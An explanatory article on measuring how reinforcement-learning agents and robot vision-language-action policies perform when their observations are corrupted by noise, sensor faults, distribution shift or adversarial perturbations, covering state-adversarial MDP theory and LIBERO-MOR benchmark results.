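# Testing AI Agents Under Sensor Noise and Deceptive Observations

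## What does an agent test measure, and how can observations be corrupted?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses what to do next. Agents can drive cars, steer robot arms, play video games or do office work with software tools. Developers usually judge an agent by how often it succeeds at a set of tasks while its cameras, sensors and other inputs are working properly. In use, those inputs can be noisy, broken or forged. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS position. If the reported position is slightly wrong, the car can follow a route that would be safe from that position but leads into a wall from the real one. A test with accurate GPS would not reveal this failure.

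### The loop between an agent and its environment

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The *state* is the actual condition of the world at a given moment: where the car, the road and the wall are. The *observation* is whatever reaches the agent about that state, such as a camera image, a joint angle or a software tool's reply. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into *actions*. After each action the environment moves to a new state and yields a *reward*, a number that measures progress by the designer's standard. One attempt at a task, from start to finish, is an *episode*, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards, often with later ones counting for less:

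$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), γ is 0.99, so a single reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Many robot tests don't add up rewards and record only whether each episode succeeds or fails, so the score is the share of episodes that succeed.

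The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor, and the probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The basic model also assumes that the agent observes the state itself. Murphy relaxes this assumption in the partially observable version, where the agent might see only the stretch of maze in front of it, and the same view of a door could come from several places that require different moves. An agent can lack information in this way even when every sensor works perfectly. If observations are corrupted, they may also be false.

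Zhang and colleagues write $s$ for the true state and $\nu(s)$ for the false one that the agent sees. The policy chooses an action based on $\nu(s)$, but the next state and the reward depend on that action and the true state $s$. A decision problem in which an adversary changes the agent's observations in this way is a *state-adversarial Markov decision process* (SA-MDP).

An agent test is normally a *closed loop*: the agent's actions change what it observes next, so errors can build up. An image classifier's mistake on one photograph, by contrast, doesn't affect the next. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, measured this build-up in two vision-language-action (VLA) models, π0.5 and GR00T. A VLA model is a robot policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. In simulation, the researchers froze the image from the robot's wrist camera. For the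 first 20 steps, about a second, the arm's commands pointed in almost the same direction as in a normal run, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99 to 1.00, where 1 means the same direction. A one-second test would have missed the fault, but by steps 50 to 79 the similarity was between −0.10 and 0.07, meaning the directions were almost unrelated.

### Noise, faults, shifts and forgeries

Random noise is the easiest corruption to add. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks, lets the tester add a random number to the observed state, drawn either from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution or evenly from a fixed interval. This is called *random corruption* because it does not depend on the agent's weaknesses. When the errors are independent and average zero, an agent can cancel much of the noise by combining several readings in a row.

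Sensor faults tend to last, and pooling readings does little to reduce an error that is always in the same direction. Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, added a constant 0.3 radians per second, about 17 degrees, to the turning rate that a simulated four-legged robot read from its gyroscope. The robot failed to walk properly in all 16 episodes. They also injected stuck readings, drift, dropout, spikes and false foot contacts. Fault names vary between papers. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), a study of programs that predict time series, uses "drift" to mean a constant bias, which Ziegler and colleagues would class as an offset. Readers comparing two fault tests therefore have to rely on the formulas, not the names.

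When a reading is missing, something has to replace it, because the policy still needs a number or an image as input. Suh and colleagues compared two replacements for a lost camera view: an all-black image, and the last good frame repeated for the rest of the episode. GR00T still completed 51.6% of its tasks when the camera that overlooks the scene was blacked out. When the same camera was frozen, neither GR00T nor π0.5 completed more than 9.3%. A plausible explanation is that a black image is visibly different from a working one, while a frozen image looks normal but no longer shows the current scene.

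Delayed observations, a milder fault than frozen ones, accurately describe an earlier moment. *Alpha* (2026), a fault-injection study of robot arms directed by language models, simulates communication delays, dropped frames and badly synchronised processing by giving the planner an old snapshot of the scene. Its three settings specified lags of 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds, but the simulator had only half a second of history stored at the time of the planner's query, so all three produced the same half-second lag. If the study had reported only the settings, readers might have concluded from the flat results that the agent tolerates longer delays.

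Observations can also change when nothing is broken. Dimming the lights or moving the camera changes the image of the same arrangement of objects. This is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions an agent was trained in and those it meets later. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies such shifts by the part of the loop that changes. A new viewpoint or new lighting alters the observation mechanism, $p(o|s)$, the probability of each observation $o$ given the state $s$. An icy road alters the dynamics, so an agent can skid even if it sees the ice clearly. Other shifts affect the starting state, the reward or the way the agent's chosen actions are carried out. Wibowo and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness should specify the kind of shift it covers, since success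 against one kind does not establish success against another.

*Adversarial corruption* is the deliberate falsification of observations to make the agent do badly. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to attacks on machine learning, describes an experiment in which black and white stickers on road signs defeated a program that reads them. For an agent built on a language model, a forged web page or tool reply can serve the same purpose. A faulty receiver and a forger could produce the same wrong GPS reading, but the forger looks for errors that the agent handles badly, while faults occur regardless of how the agent handles them.

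### What an attacker may know and change

A useful test includes a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker knows, what it can change, how much and how often. Without limits, an attacker could show the agent anything, even that the car is on another continent, and the test would be trivial.

For "how much", Zhang and colleagues define a *perturbation set* $B(s)$, which holds every false observation that the attacker may show in place of the true state $s$. For the car it might be all positions within five metres of the real one. Most experiments describe the set by a *perturbation budget*, written ε (epsilon): the largest change to an observation that the test allows. Measuring "largest" takes a norm, a rule for the size of a change $\delta$ that has many components:

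$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single component, and the L2 norm is straight-line distance. The choice matters a good deal for images. An input of four 84 × 84 greyscale images, with brightness from 0 to 1, contains 28,224 numbers. An L-infinity budget of 0.001 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.001. Changing them all by the full amount gives an L2 norm of 0.001 × √28,224, or 0.168. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.168 could make that same change or instead change a single pixel by 0.168. For a robot whose observation mixes angles, speeds and forces, a single ε is meaningful only if the tester has put those quantities on a common scale.

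The threat model should also specify when corruption occurs. Gu and colleagues allow corruption at every step, once per episode or at other intervals. Suh and colleagues found that when a fault begins can matter as much as the type of fault. In one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 21.3% of episodes when the wrist camera went black at the start, and in 77.3% when it went black after the gripper had closed.

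Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the agent. A *white-box* attack uses access to the agent's internal parameters, and a *black-box* attack does not. NIST adds a gray-box range in between, which includes attackers who know a network's design but not its parameters. Few real attackers would have full access, but testing under that assumption probes the worst case, according to NIST.

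The practice of corrupting only what a trained agent sees, leaving its task unchanged, and comparing its scores dates from 2017. Researchers had known since 2013 that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried such changes on agents trained to play four Atari games, altering the images just before they reached the network. In many cases a white-box attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.001 cut the agent's average return by half or more, and agents from all three training algorithms they tried were vulnerable. Brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, too coarse to store such a change, so the attacker would have needed to write directly to the network's input. When Huang and colleagues instead limited the total change summed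 over all pixels, one attack on a Pong player drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent lost the point. Black-box attacks, computed on a separately trained agent, were weaker but still did significant damage in most games. Kos and Song reported similar attacks on Pong at about the same time, in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017). The agents in those experiments were small networks, each trained on a single game, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the method is still used. Research now extends well beyond images, and *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks on rewards, actions, policies and environments as well as observations.

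### Three things a clean score might predict

Measuring how corrupted observations affect an agent takes two scores. The *clean score* is the agent's return or success rate when its observations are uncorrupted. The *perturbed score* is the same measure on the same tasks when they are corrupted. The *absolute drop* is the clean score minus the perturbed score, and the *retention ratio* is the perturbed score divided by the clean score.

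*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports all of these measures for seven VLA models on 40 simulated robot-arm tasks. Each model ran 200 clean episodes and 13,200 perturbed ones, covering 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. Thirteen affect camera images or the robot's readings of its own joints and position. Four change the written instruction, and five act on the robot's movements or the scene, so the perturbed score reflects more than corrupted observations. Three of the models illustrate how the measures behave.

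| Model | Clean score (%) | Perturbed score (%) | Absolute drop (points) | Retention ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA-VLA | 95.00 | 49.67 | 45.33 | 52.29 |
| CogACT | 94.00 | 58.33 | 35.67 | 62.06 |
| UniVLA | 79.00 | 39.68 | 39.32 | 50.23 |

UniVLA loses fewer points than AVA-VLA but a larger share of its original score, so which model is more robust depends on whether robustness means a smaller absolute drop or a smaller relative one.

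An agent's clean score might predict its score under corruption, its rank among other agents under corruption, or the fraction of its clean score that it loses. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. If a corruption halved every agent's success rate, for example, the ranking would stay the same, but a clean score of 90% would overestimate the corrupted score by 45 points.

Someone deciding whether a robot is fit to use at all needs to consider the level of its scores. The results for the seven models in *LIBERO-MOR* are discouraging. Clean scores ranged from 79% to 97%, while perturbed scores ranged from about 40% to 63%. The size of the gap also depends on which disturbances were in the mixture, and a clean score doesn't measure their effect.

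Ranking matters to someone choosing between agents, and it can hold even when scores fall sharply. The two models with the best clean scores in that benchmark also had the two best perturbed scores, and the bottom two kept their places as well. In the middle, CogACT overtook AVA-VLA. Chen and colleagues present this as a change of order, but AVA-VLA's clean lead was only one percentage point, or two episodes out of 200. The stronger finding is that two agents with nearly equal clean scores ended up almost nine points apart. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports a reversal from a wider gap. FastWAM led π0.5 by 97.8% to 93.3% under normal conditions but trailed it by 70.1% to 73.8% when conditions changed during the run, though those changes included moved objects as well as altered observations.

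Relative loss indicates whether an agent depends unusually heavily on good inputs, which the clean score may not show. GR00T and AVA-VLA both scored exactly 95.00% on the clean *LIBERO-MOR* tasks, but under perturbation GR00T retained 60.40% of its success and AVA-VLA retained 52.29%.

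## Can a clean score guarantee anything once observations are corrupted?

In general it can't. Zhang and colleagues built a decision problem with only three states in which the policy with the best possible clean score earns nothing once an adversary falsifies its observations. A guarantee needs more information than the score, such as how much the policy's actions change between similar observations, or how inaccurate a sensor may become.

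### A policy's value under the strongest adversary

The value of a policy π in state $s$, written $V_\pi(s)$, is the average return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows π with accurate observations. Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary in an SA-MDP picks the false state $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$ by a fixed rule that depends only on the current true state. Different policies have different weaknesses, so each has its own strongest adversary, the one that lowers its value the most. The value under that adversary, $\tilde V_\pi(s)$, satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

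$$\tilde V_\pi(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V_\pi(s')\right]$$

The bracket holds the immediate reward $R$ plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$. The two sums average this total over the actions the policy might take and the states that might follow. The adversary picks the false state $\hat s$ that minimizes this average.

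Repeated substitution solves the equation. It starts with a guess of zero for every state, computes the right-hand side, and uses the results as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge. Zhang and colleagues also showed that finding the strongest adversary for a fixed policy amounts to solving an ordinary MDP. Its "actions" are the false states, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. A strongest adversary therefore always exists and never needs to randomise.

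This calculation goes through every state and requires all the transition probabilities, so it is practical only for small problems. For a neural network that reads camera images, testers have to run specific attacks instead, and an attack they didn't try might lower the score further.

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) allows for imperfect observations, but it doesn't fully cover adversarial ones because it gives each observation a fixed probability in each state. Suppose a GPS receiver reports a position five metres too far left in 1% of its readings. In a POMDP, those readings make up 1% of the average, whatever route planner the car uses. An adversary that can produce the same error can produce it every time, and can switch to an error on the right if a different planner handles that one worse. For any single policy, a POMDP could represent the strongest adversary as one observation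 function. But a search for the best policy has to compare many policies, and no single function represents the worst case for all of them.

### From 100 to zero in three states

The example from Zhang and colleagues has three states, S1, S2 and S3. The agent can stay in its current state or move on, from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3 and from S3 back to S1. It earns a reward of 1 for moving on from S1 or staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. (The transition table in the paper's appendix contains errors, but these rules reproduce the paper's values.) With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives the highest possible return, 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

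With accurate observations, the best policy is to move on from S1 and then stay, which has a value of 100 from any start. If an adversary can show the agent any state in place of any other, the value of this policy falls to 0 from every start. The adversary shows S2 when the agent is in S1, so the agent stays there and earns nothing. It shows S1 when the agent is in S2 or S3, so the agent keeps moving on without reward until it reaches S1 and gets stuck.

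An agent that ignores its observations and flips a fair coin does better. Exactly one of the two actions is rewarded in each state, so this agent averages 0.5 per step, or 50 in total, whatever the adversary does.

| Policy | Clean value from S1, S2, S3 | Value under attack from S1, S2, S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Move on in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Flip a coin | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
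| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 |

For policies between the coin-flipper and the clean optimum, each point added to the clean score lowers the score under attack by one point. A policy that picks the rewarded action 60% of the time in each state has a clean score of 60, which the adversary can cut to 40. At 90%, the clean score is 90 and the adversary can cut it to 10. Ranking these policies by clean score therefore reverses their ranking under attack.

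Two theorems follow from the example. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state, is at least as good as every other policy from every state. In an SA-MDP, the best policy may have to be stochastic. Six of the example's eight deterministic policies use both actions, and the adversary can reduce those to 0 by always showing a state that triggers the wrong action. The other two are "always stay" and "always move on", and neither matches the coin-flipper's 50 from every starting state.

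There may also be no policy, even a stochastic one, that is best from every state. Such a policy would have to match the 100 that "always stay" earns from S2 and S3, so it would have to stay whenever it saw S2 or S3. The adversary can show it S1 instead, so it would also have to stay whenever it saw S1. But always staying earns nothing from S1, where the coin-flipper earns 50.

False observations cause this conflict because the agent may receive the same observation in several true states and so cannot choose separately for each. When the dynamics change instead, the agent still sees its true state and can make a separate choice in each one. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022) recount in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* that a deterministic optimal robust policy exists for that problem, under a standard condition on how the dynamics may vary.

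When no policy is best from every starting state, a benchmark can still rank policies by averaging their scores over starting states, but the ranking then depends on how likely each starting state is. For example, "always stay" averages 66.7 and beats the coin-flipper if the three states are equally likely, but it scores 0 and loses to the coin-flipper if every episode starts in S1.

The example also relies on the agent having no memory. Zhang and colleagues leave policies that use past events to future work, but memory could help here if the agent can observe its rewards. The agent could stay once, and keep staying if that earns a reward. If it doesn't, the agent must be in S1, so it moves on and stays from then on. This strategy is worth at least 99 from any starting state and doesn't use the state observations at all. Many agents receive no reward signal once deployed, but a second sensor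 that the adversary can't reach might provide similar information.

### What a small change in behaviour can cost

The coin-flipper loses nothing because its behaviour is the same whatever it sees. Zhang and colleagues generalised this into a bound on the loss. They measure the change in behaviour by the total variation distance, $D_{TV}$, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. If a driving policy brakes with probability 0.90 given the true observation and 0.89 given the false one, and otherwise carries on, the distance is 0.01. Their theorem is:

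$$\max_s \left[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\right] \le \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|$$

No state's value can fall by more than α times the largest change in action probabilities that a permitted false observation can cause.

α can be so large that the bound, though true, is useless. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, α is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802, so a change of 0.01 gives a bound of about 198. No return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only for changes below about 0.005. With γ = 0.9, α is 182 and the highest possible return is 10, so the bound is informative for changes below about 0.055. A change of 0.01 then lowers the return by at most 1.82.

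Part of the problem is that the formula is loose. A direct count, which is not in the paper, gives a smaller bound when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $D$ be the largest change in action probabilities. At each step, the agent under attack behaves as it would have on clean observations with probability at least $1-D$. Even if the first deviation forfeited all reward from then on, the loss could not exceed

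$$\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma(1-D)\right)}$$

For γ = 0.99 and $D$ = 0.01 this comes to about 50, so a policy with a clean value of 90 would keep at least 40. Small changes in behaviour can greatly reduce the return over a long task. For example, if any mistake ends all further reward, a policy that makes no mistakes on clean observations but errs 1% of the time under attack loses half its return, so no general formula based only on γ and $D$ can do better.

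Neither bound helps much with a deterministic policy. Its action either stays the same or switches completely, so $D$ is 0 or 1. A single switch makes both bounds useless, even if it happens in a state that the agent never visits. An agent can also have a small $D$ without being competent, as in the coin-flipper example. To apply either bound, a tester has to know the largest change over all states and all permitted false observations. Testing only a sample may miss the largest change and give too low a figure. Zhang and colleagues use their theorem mainly to justify a training method that penalises such changes.

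### When false observations leave the best action unchanged

The attack on the three-state agent works by disguising each state as one that calls for a different action. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, studied what happens if the adversary can't do that. Their definition uses $Q^*(s,a)$, the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible on accurate observations. The best action in a state is the one with the highest $Q^*$. From the perturbation set they keep only the false states that have the same best action as the true one:

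$$B^*(s) = \{\hat s \in B(s) : \arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\}$$

The 2024 paper assumes that $B(s)$ and $B^*(s)$ are the same for every state. A longer version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), instead defines an *intrinsic* state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP), in which the adversary may use only $B^*(s)$. Both papers conclude that a deterministic policy exists that is optimal with and without the attack, and that it is the ordinary clean-optimal policy.

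This conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption. When the adversary shows any permitted false state, the clean-optimal policy picks the same action it would have picked in the true state, as long as it breaks ties consistently. The attack therefore doesn't lower its score. No other policy can do better under attack, since none does better even with accurate observations. In the three-state problem, the assumption would let the adversary swap S2 and S3, where the best action is to stay, but would forbid all the false observations that lowered the score.

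Li and colleagues argue that the restriction hardly matters in complex tasks, because few states violate it. They prove that any state where $B(s)$ and $B^*(s)$ differ lies within the budget ε of a state where two or more actions tie for best or $Q^*$ jumps suddenly. They estimate that such states make up around $\varepsilon^d$ of the state space, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This share would be close to zero for a small ε and many dimensions.

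That estimate seems too optimistic, because it assumes that ties occur at isolated points. If $Q^*$ varies smoothly, the regions where turning left is best and where turning right is best must meet along a boundary of ties, which is usually a line or a surface. In a yard 100 metres square, with such a line running straight across it and a GPS error of up to one metre, the positions within a metre of the line make up 2% of the yard, while those within a metre of an isolated point make up only 0.03%. The share near a boundary shrinks roughly in proportion to ε, which in more than one dimension is much slower than $\varepsilon^d$.

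The share of the state space where the best action changes over a short distance is a poor measure of risk. A delivery robot may spend much of its time in such places, near doorways and kerbs, and one wrong turn there can end the episode.

The assumption is more plausible for some kinds of corruption than others. A tiny change in the brightness of every pixel doesn't make a ball on the left of the screen look like a ball on the right, so the best action in an Atari game should stay the same. Experiments by Li and colleagues give the assumption some support. On four Atari games, agents trained with their method earned nearly the same rewards with and without a standard white-box attack. But a frozen camera frame or a forged GPS position can be an ordinary observation of some other state, where a different action is best. The result offers little reassurance about such faults and forgeries.

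### Why training can miss a robust policy

Even when the same policy is optimal with clean and corrupted observations, training can produce a different policy with almost the same clean score. Value-based methods, such as Q-learning, train a network to approximate the optimal action values $Q^*$, usually by minimizing an average error, and then take the action with the highest estimate. Li and colleagues proved that, for some decision problems, an approximation can have an arbitrarily small average error and pick the wrong action in very few states, yet still be vulnerable to a harmful false observation in almost every state.

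A made-up example shows how this is possible. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and an adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.01. Suppose also that the network picks the wrong action only in 100 evenly spaced intervals, each 0.00001 wide. Together they cover 0.1% of the states, so they barely lower the clean score. Random errors would also land in one of them only about 0.1% of the time. But every state is within 0.01 of an interval, so the adversary can trigger the wrong action from any state.

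Keeping the largest error small, rather than the average error, rules out such slivers except where two actions are almost equally good. In the problem that Li and colleagues analyse, the vulnerable share then falls to roughly 2ε, so their training method minimises a stand-in for the largest error. The theorem proves that fragile approximations exist, but not that ordinary training finds them. Tiny perturbations did damage the Atari agents that Huang and colleagues tested, which suggests that ordinary training often finds something similar.

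Other methods adjust the policy directly in small steps that raise its score. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025), such methods are guaranteed only to converge to stationary points, where the slope is zero and small adjustments no longer bring a clear gain. A stationary point can be far from the best policy overall. Under the ISA-MDP assumption, ordinary training and training against the strongest adversary have the same best policy, but they tend to stop at different policies. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, ordinary training reached a return of 5,381 with clean observations but −3,107 under the worst of six kinds of corruption. Adversarial training reached 1,709 with clean observations and 1,648 under the worst corruption. If the assumption holds for Ant, neither method found the shared optimum. Li,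 Lv and colleagues suggest that the strongest adversary creates many additional stationary points with low returns, where training gets stuck.

### How far can a sensor drift?

Ordinary sensor error has no adversary behind it. An operator may care less about the worst possible reading than about how unreliable a sensor can become before the agent is no longer good enough. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, compute this for a fixed policy. They start from a POMDP in which $Z_0(o|a,s')$ is the original probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The operator chooses an acceptable loss of value, Δ. The method then finds the largest drift δ for which

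$$V_{Z_0} - V_{Z'} \le \Delta \quad \text{whenever} \quad |Z'(o|a,s') - Z_0(o|a,s')| \le \delta \text{ for all } o, a, s'$$

Here $V_Z$ is the policy's value when the sensor follows the probabilities $Z$. The perturbation budget ε limits how far a reading may be from the truth, while the drift δ limits how much more often wrong readings may occur.

A larger δ includes all the sensor models that a smaller one does, so the worst value can only fall or stay the same as δ grows. This means the search can halve the interval at each step, testing δ = 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and so on until the interval is small enough. Most of the computation goes into finding the worst value over all the sensor models within δ, which each test requires.

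Kraske and colleagues define the worst case in two ways. In the *sticky* version, the altered probabilities depend only on the state and the action and stay fixed for the whole run, as they would for a miscalibrated instrument. In the *non-sticky* version, they may also depend on everything the agent has done and observed so far. This allows more ways to do harm, so the tolerable drift is never larger than in the sticky version. The non-sticky version is also easier to compute. It handled a model of about 1.5 million states in 31 minutes, whereas the sticky method ran out of memory on two small benchmark problems.

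One of their examples is a rover that has to decide whether to cross a patch of sand. It can cross if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular, and otherwise it gets stuck. It measures size and then texture, and each reading is right 99% of the time. Crossing successfully earns 1, driving around earns 0.9 and getting stuck earns 0. All four kinds of sand are equally likely, so the policy's value with the original sensors is about 0.94.

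If the sand is large and angular, the rover should drive around it. When the rover reads the size correctly, a false "smooth" reading sends it into the sand. When it misreads the size as small, the same false reading keeps it out, because small, smooth sand also looks impassable. A sticky sensor has to misread texture equally often in both cases, so some of its errors do no harm. A non-sticky sensor can give whichever texture reading sends the rover into the sand in each case. With a drift of 0.1, the worst value is 0.8521 for the sticky sensor and 0.8466 for the non-sticky one.

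If the operator accepts a 10% loss of value, the tolerable drift is 0.1078 in the sticky version and 0.1006 in the non-sticky one. This means the rover keeps at least 90% of its value as long as each sensor is still right about 89% of the time. This guarantee depends on an accurate model of the task and the original sensors, and it assumes that the drifting sensor never produces a reading that was impossible before. A camera that suddenly goes black would violate that assumption. Policies that work from raw images are also far too large for the method.

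Tolerance for drift varies widely between tasks. Kraske and colleagues calculated how much drift lowers a near-optimal policy's value by 5% in two standard test problems. In Tiger, where the agent listens to work out which of two doors hides a tiger, it took drift of 0.0031. In RockSample, where a rover with a noisy sensor decides which rocks to collect, it took 0.1413, about 45 times as much. Even unlimited drift lowered the RockSample policy's value by only 35%, because much of its reward doesn't depend on the sensor.

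Policies for the same job can also differ in how much measurement error they tolerate. In a factory example, one inspection policy is designed for a machine that is 99% accurate, and another for a machine that is about 90% accurate. Each policy accepts about one in 100 faulty parts when used with its own machine. Kraske and colleagues computed how inaccurate the measurements could become before the share of faulty parts accepted rose by a given amount. The policy designed for the less accurate machine tolerated more total inaccuracy over most of the range. Some of that advantage exists because its machine is already wrong about 10% of the time, but the advantage can't be seen by comparing the shares of faulty parts the two policies originally accept.

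## How well do clean scores predict performance under sensor noise and faults?

Clean scores roughly predict how robot policies will rank when a test averages over many kinds of corruption. They are much less useful for predicting how often a particular robot will succeed with a bad sensor, or which fault will make it fail. Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. The tasks come in four groups of ten. Spatial tasks differ mainly in where things are, Object tasks in which object to pick up, and Goal tasks in what to do with the objects. Long tasks have several steps, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door.

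### Seven robot policies on the same tasks

Chen and colleagues ran each of the 40 tasks with five random seeds, for a total of 93,800 episodes across seven VLA models. Thirteen of their 22 disturbances corrupt the robot's observations. Ten of these alter the camera images: random noise, motion blur, defocus blur, JPEG compression, brightness, shadows, splashes of liquid, a patch that hides part of the view, camera shake and a moved camera. The other three alter the robot's readings of its own body: noise in the joint angles, noise in the reported position of the hand, and missing readings.

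The paper gives separate success rates for the camera and body disturbances, but not for the 13 together. Each disturbance had the same number of episodes, so a weighted average supplies the missing figure. For π0.5:

$$\frac{10 \times 56.23 + 3 \times 64.72}{13} = 58.19$$

Dividing by the clean score of 97.00 gives a retention ratio of 60.0%. The last two columns below show the results of this calculation for all seven models.

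| Model | Clean (%) | All 22 (%) | Camera, 10 (%) | Body, 3 (%) | Those 13 together (%) | Retention on the 13 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 56.2 | 64.7 | 58.2 | 60.0 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | 60.9 | 49.7 | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| GR00T | 95.0 | 57.4 | 57.1 | 53.5 | 56.2 | 59.2 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | 51.2 | 39.8 | 48.5 | 51.1 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.9 |
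| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 41.7 | 46.2 | 50.0 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | 31.2 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 43.2 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Chen and colleagues don't report it, but it is easy to work out from their scores. Four models have the same place in the clean ranking and in the ranking over all 22 disturbances. GR00T and AVA-VLA share third place in the clean ranking, so each counts as 3.5, and they finish fourth and fifth. CogACT rises from fifth to third. The squared differences in rank add up to 0.25 + 2.25 + 4 = 6.5, and with seven models the correlation is

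$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6.5}{7 \times (7^2 - 1)} = 0.88$$

The same calculation gives 0.85 for the 13 observation disturbances together, but only 0.61 for the camera disturbances and 0.47 for the body readings. Averaging over many disturbances lets a model's strengths in one area offset its weaknesses in another, so the combined figure overstates how well the clean score predicts performance for either type of sensor.

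Even a correlation of 0.88 is weak evidence when it is based on only seven models. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.98. UniVLA also raises the correlation, because it is last by a wide margin on both measures. Without it, the rank correlation falls to 0.81 for all 22 disturbances and 0.75 for the 13. The linear correlation for all 22, which reflects the size of the gaps between models, falls from 0.85 to 0.74.

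UniVLA may not be a weak model. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the same released version with a clean score of 95.2%, not 79%, so part of the gap could come from the test set-up. The other six models all scored between 92.5% and 97%. With 200 clean episodes each, chance could move any of those scores by about three points either way, which is enough to reorder most of them.

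A clean score is a poor guide to how well a model performs under sensor noise and faults. GR00T, AVA-VLA and TBD-VLA had clean scores within half a point of one another, but their scores on the 13 observation disturbances ranged from 48.5% to 58.3%.

### Similar averages, opposite failures

π0.5 and TBD-VLA look almost interchangeable in the table, with combined scores of 58.2% and 58.3%. They fail under opposite conditions:

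| Corruption | Model | Mild (%) | Medium (%) | Strong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | π0.5 | 65.0 | 34.5 | 0.5 |
| Motion blur | TBD-VLA | 65.5 | 66.5 | 64.5 |
| Missing body readings | π0.5 | 69.5 | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| Missing body readings | TBD-VLA | 68.0 | 39.5 | 0.5 |

TBD-VLA is the better choice for a camera on a vibrating arm, and π0.5 is better when joint sensors are unreliable. Neither the clean score nor the combined perturbed score would help someone choose between them. GR00T and AVA-VLA differ almost as sharply. Both scored 95% with clean observations, but when all body readings were missing, GR00T succeeded in 64.5% of episodes and AVA-VLA in about 5%.

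Some disturbances are bad for every model. Hiding 10%, 20% or 40% of the image was the worst overall. Models retained an average of 32.7% of their clean success, and even the best retained only 44.2%. Noise in the reported hand position was the next worst, with an average of 39.1%. The average for motion blur was higher, at 45.9%, but UniVLA retained 2.3% and the best model 68.6%. When models differ this much, their average is of little use to anyone who has to deploy one of them.

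### Why do nearly invisible changes cost so much?

The mildest settings in *LIBERO-MOR* produce suspiciously large losses. JPEG compression at quality 90 is hard to see, yet π0.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5% and GR00T from 95.0% to 61.5%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range cut TBD-VLA's score from 95.5% to 65.5%, but with five times as much noise the score was 66.0%. Chen and colleagues don't explain this pattern.

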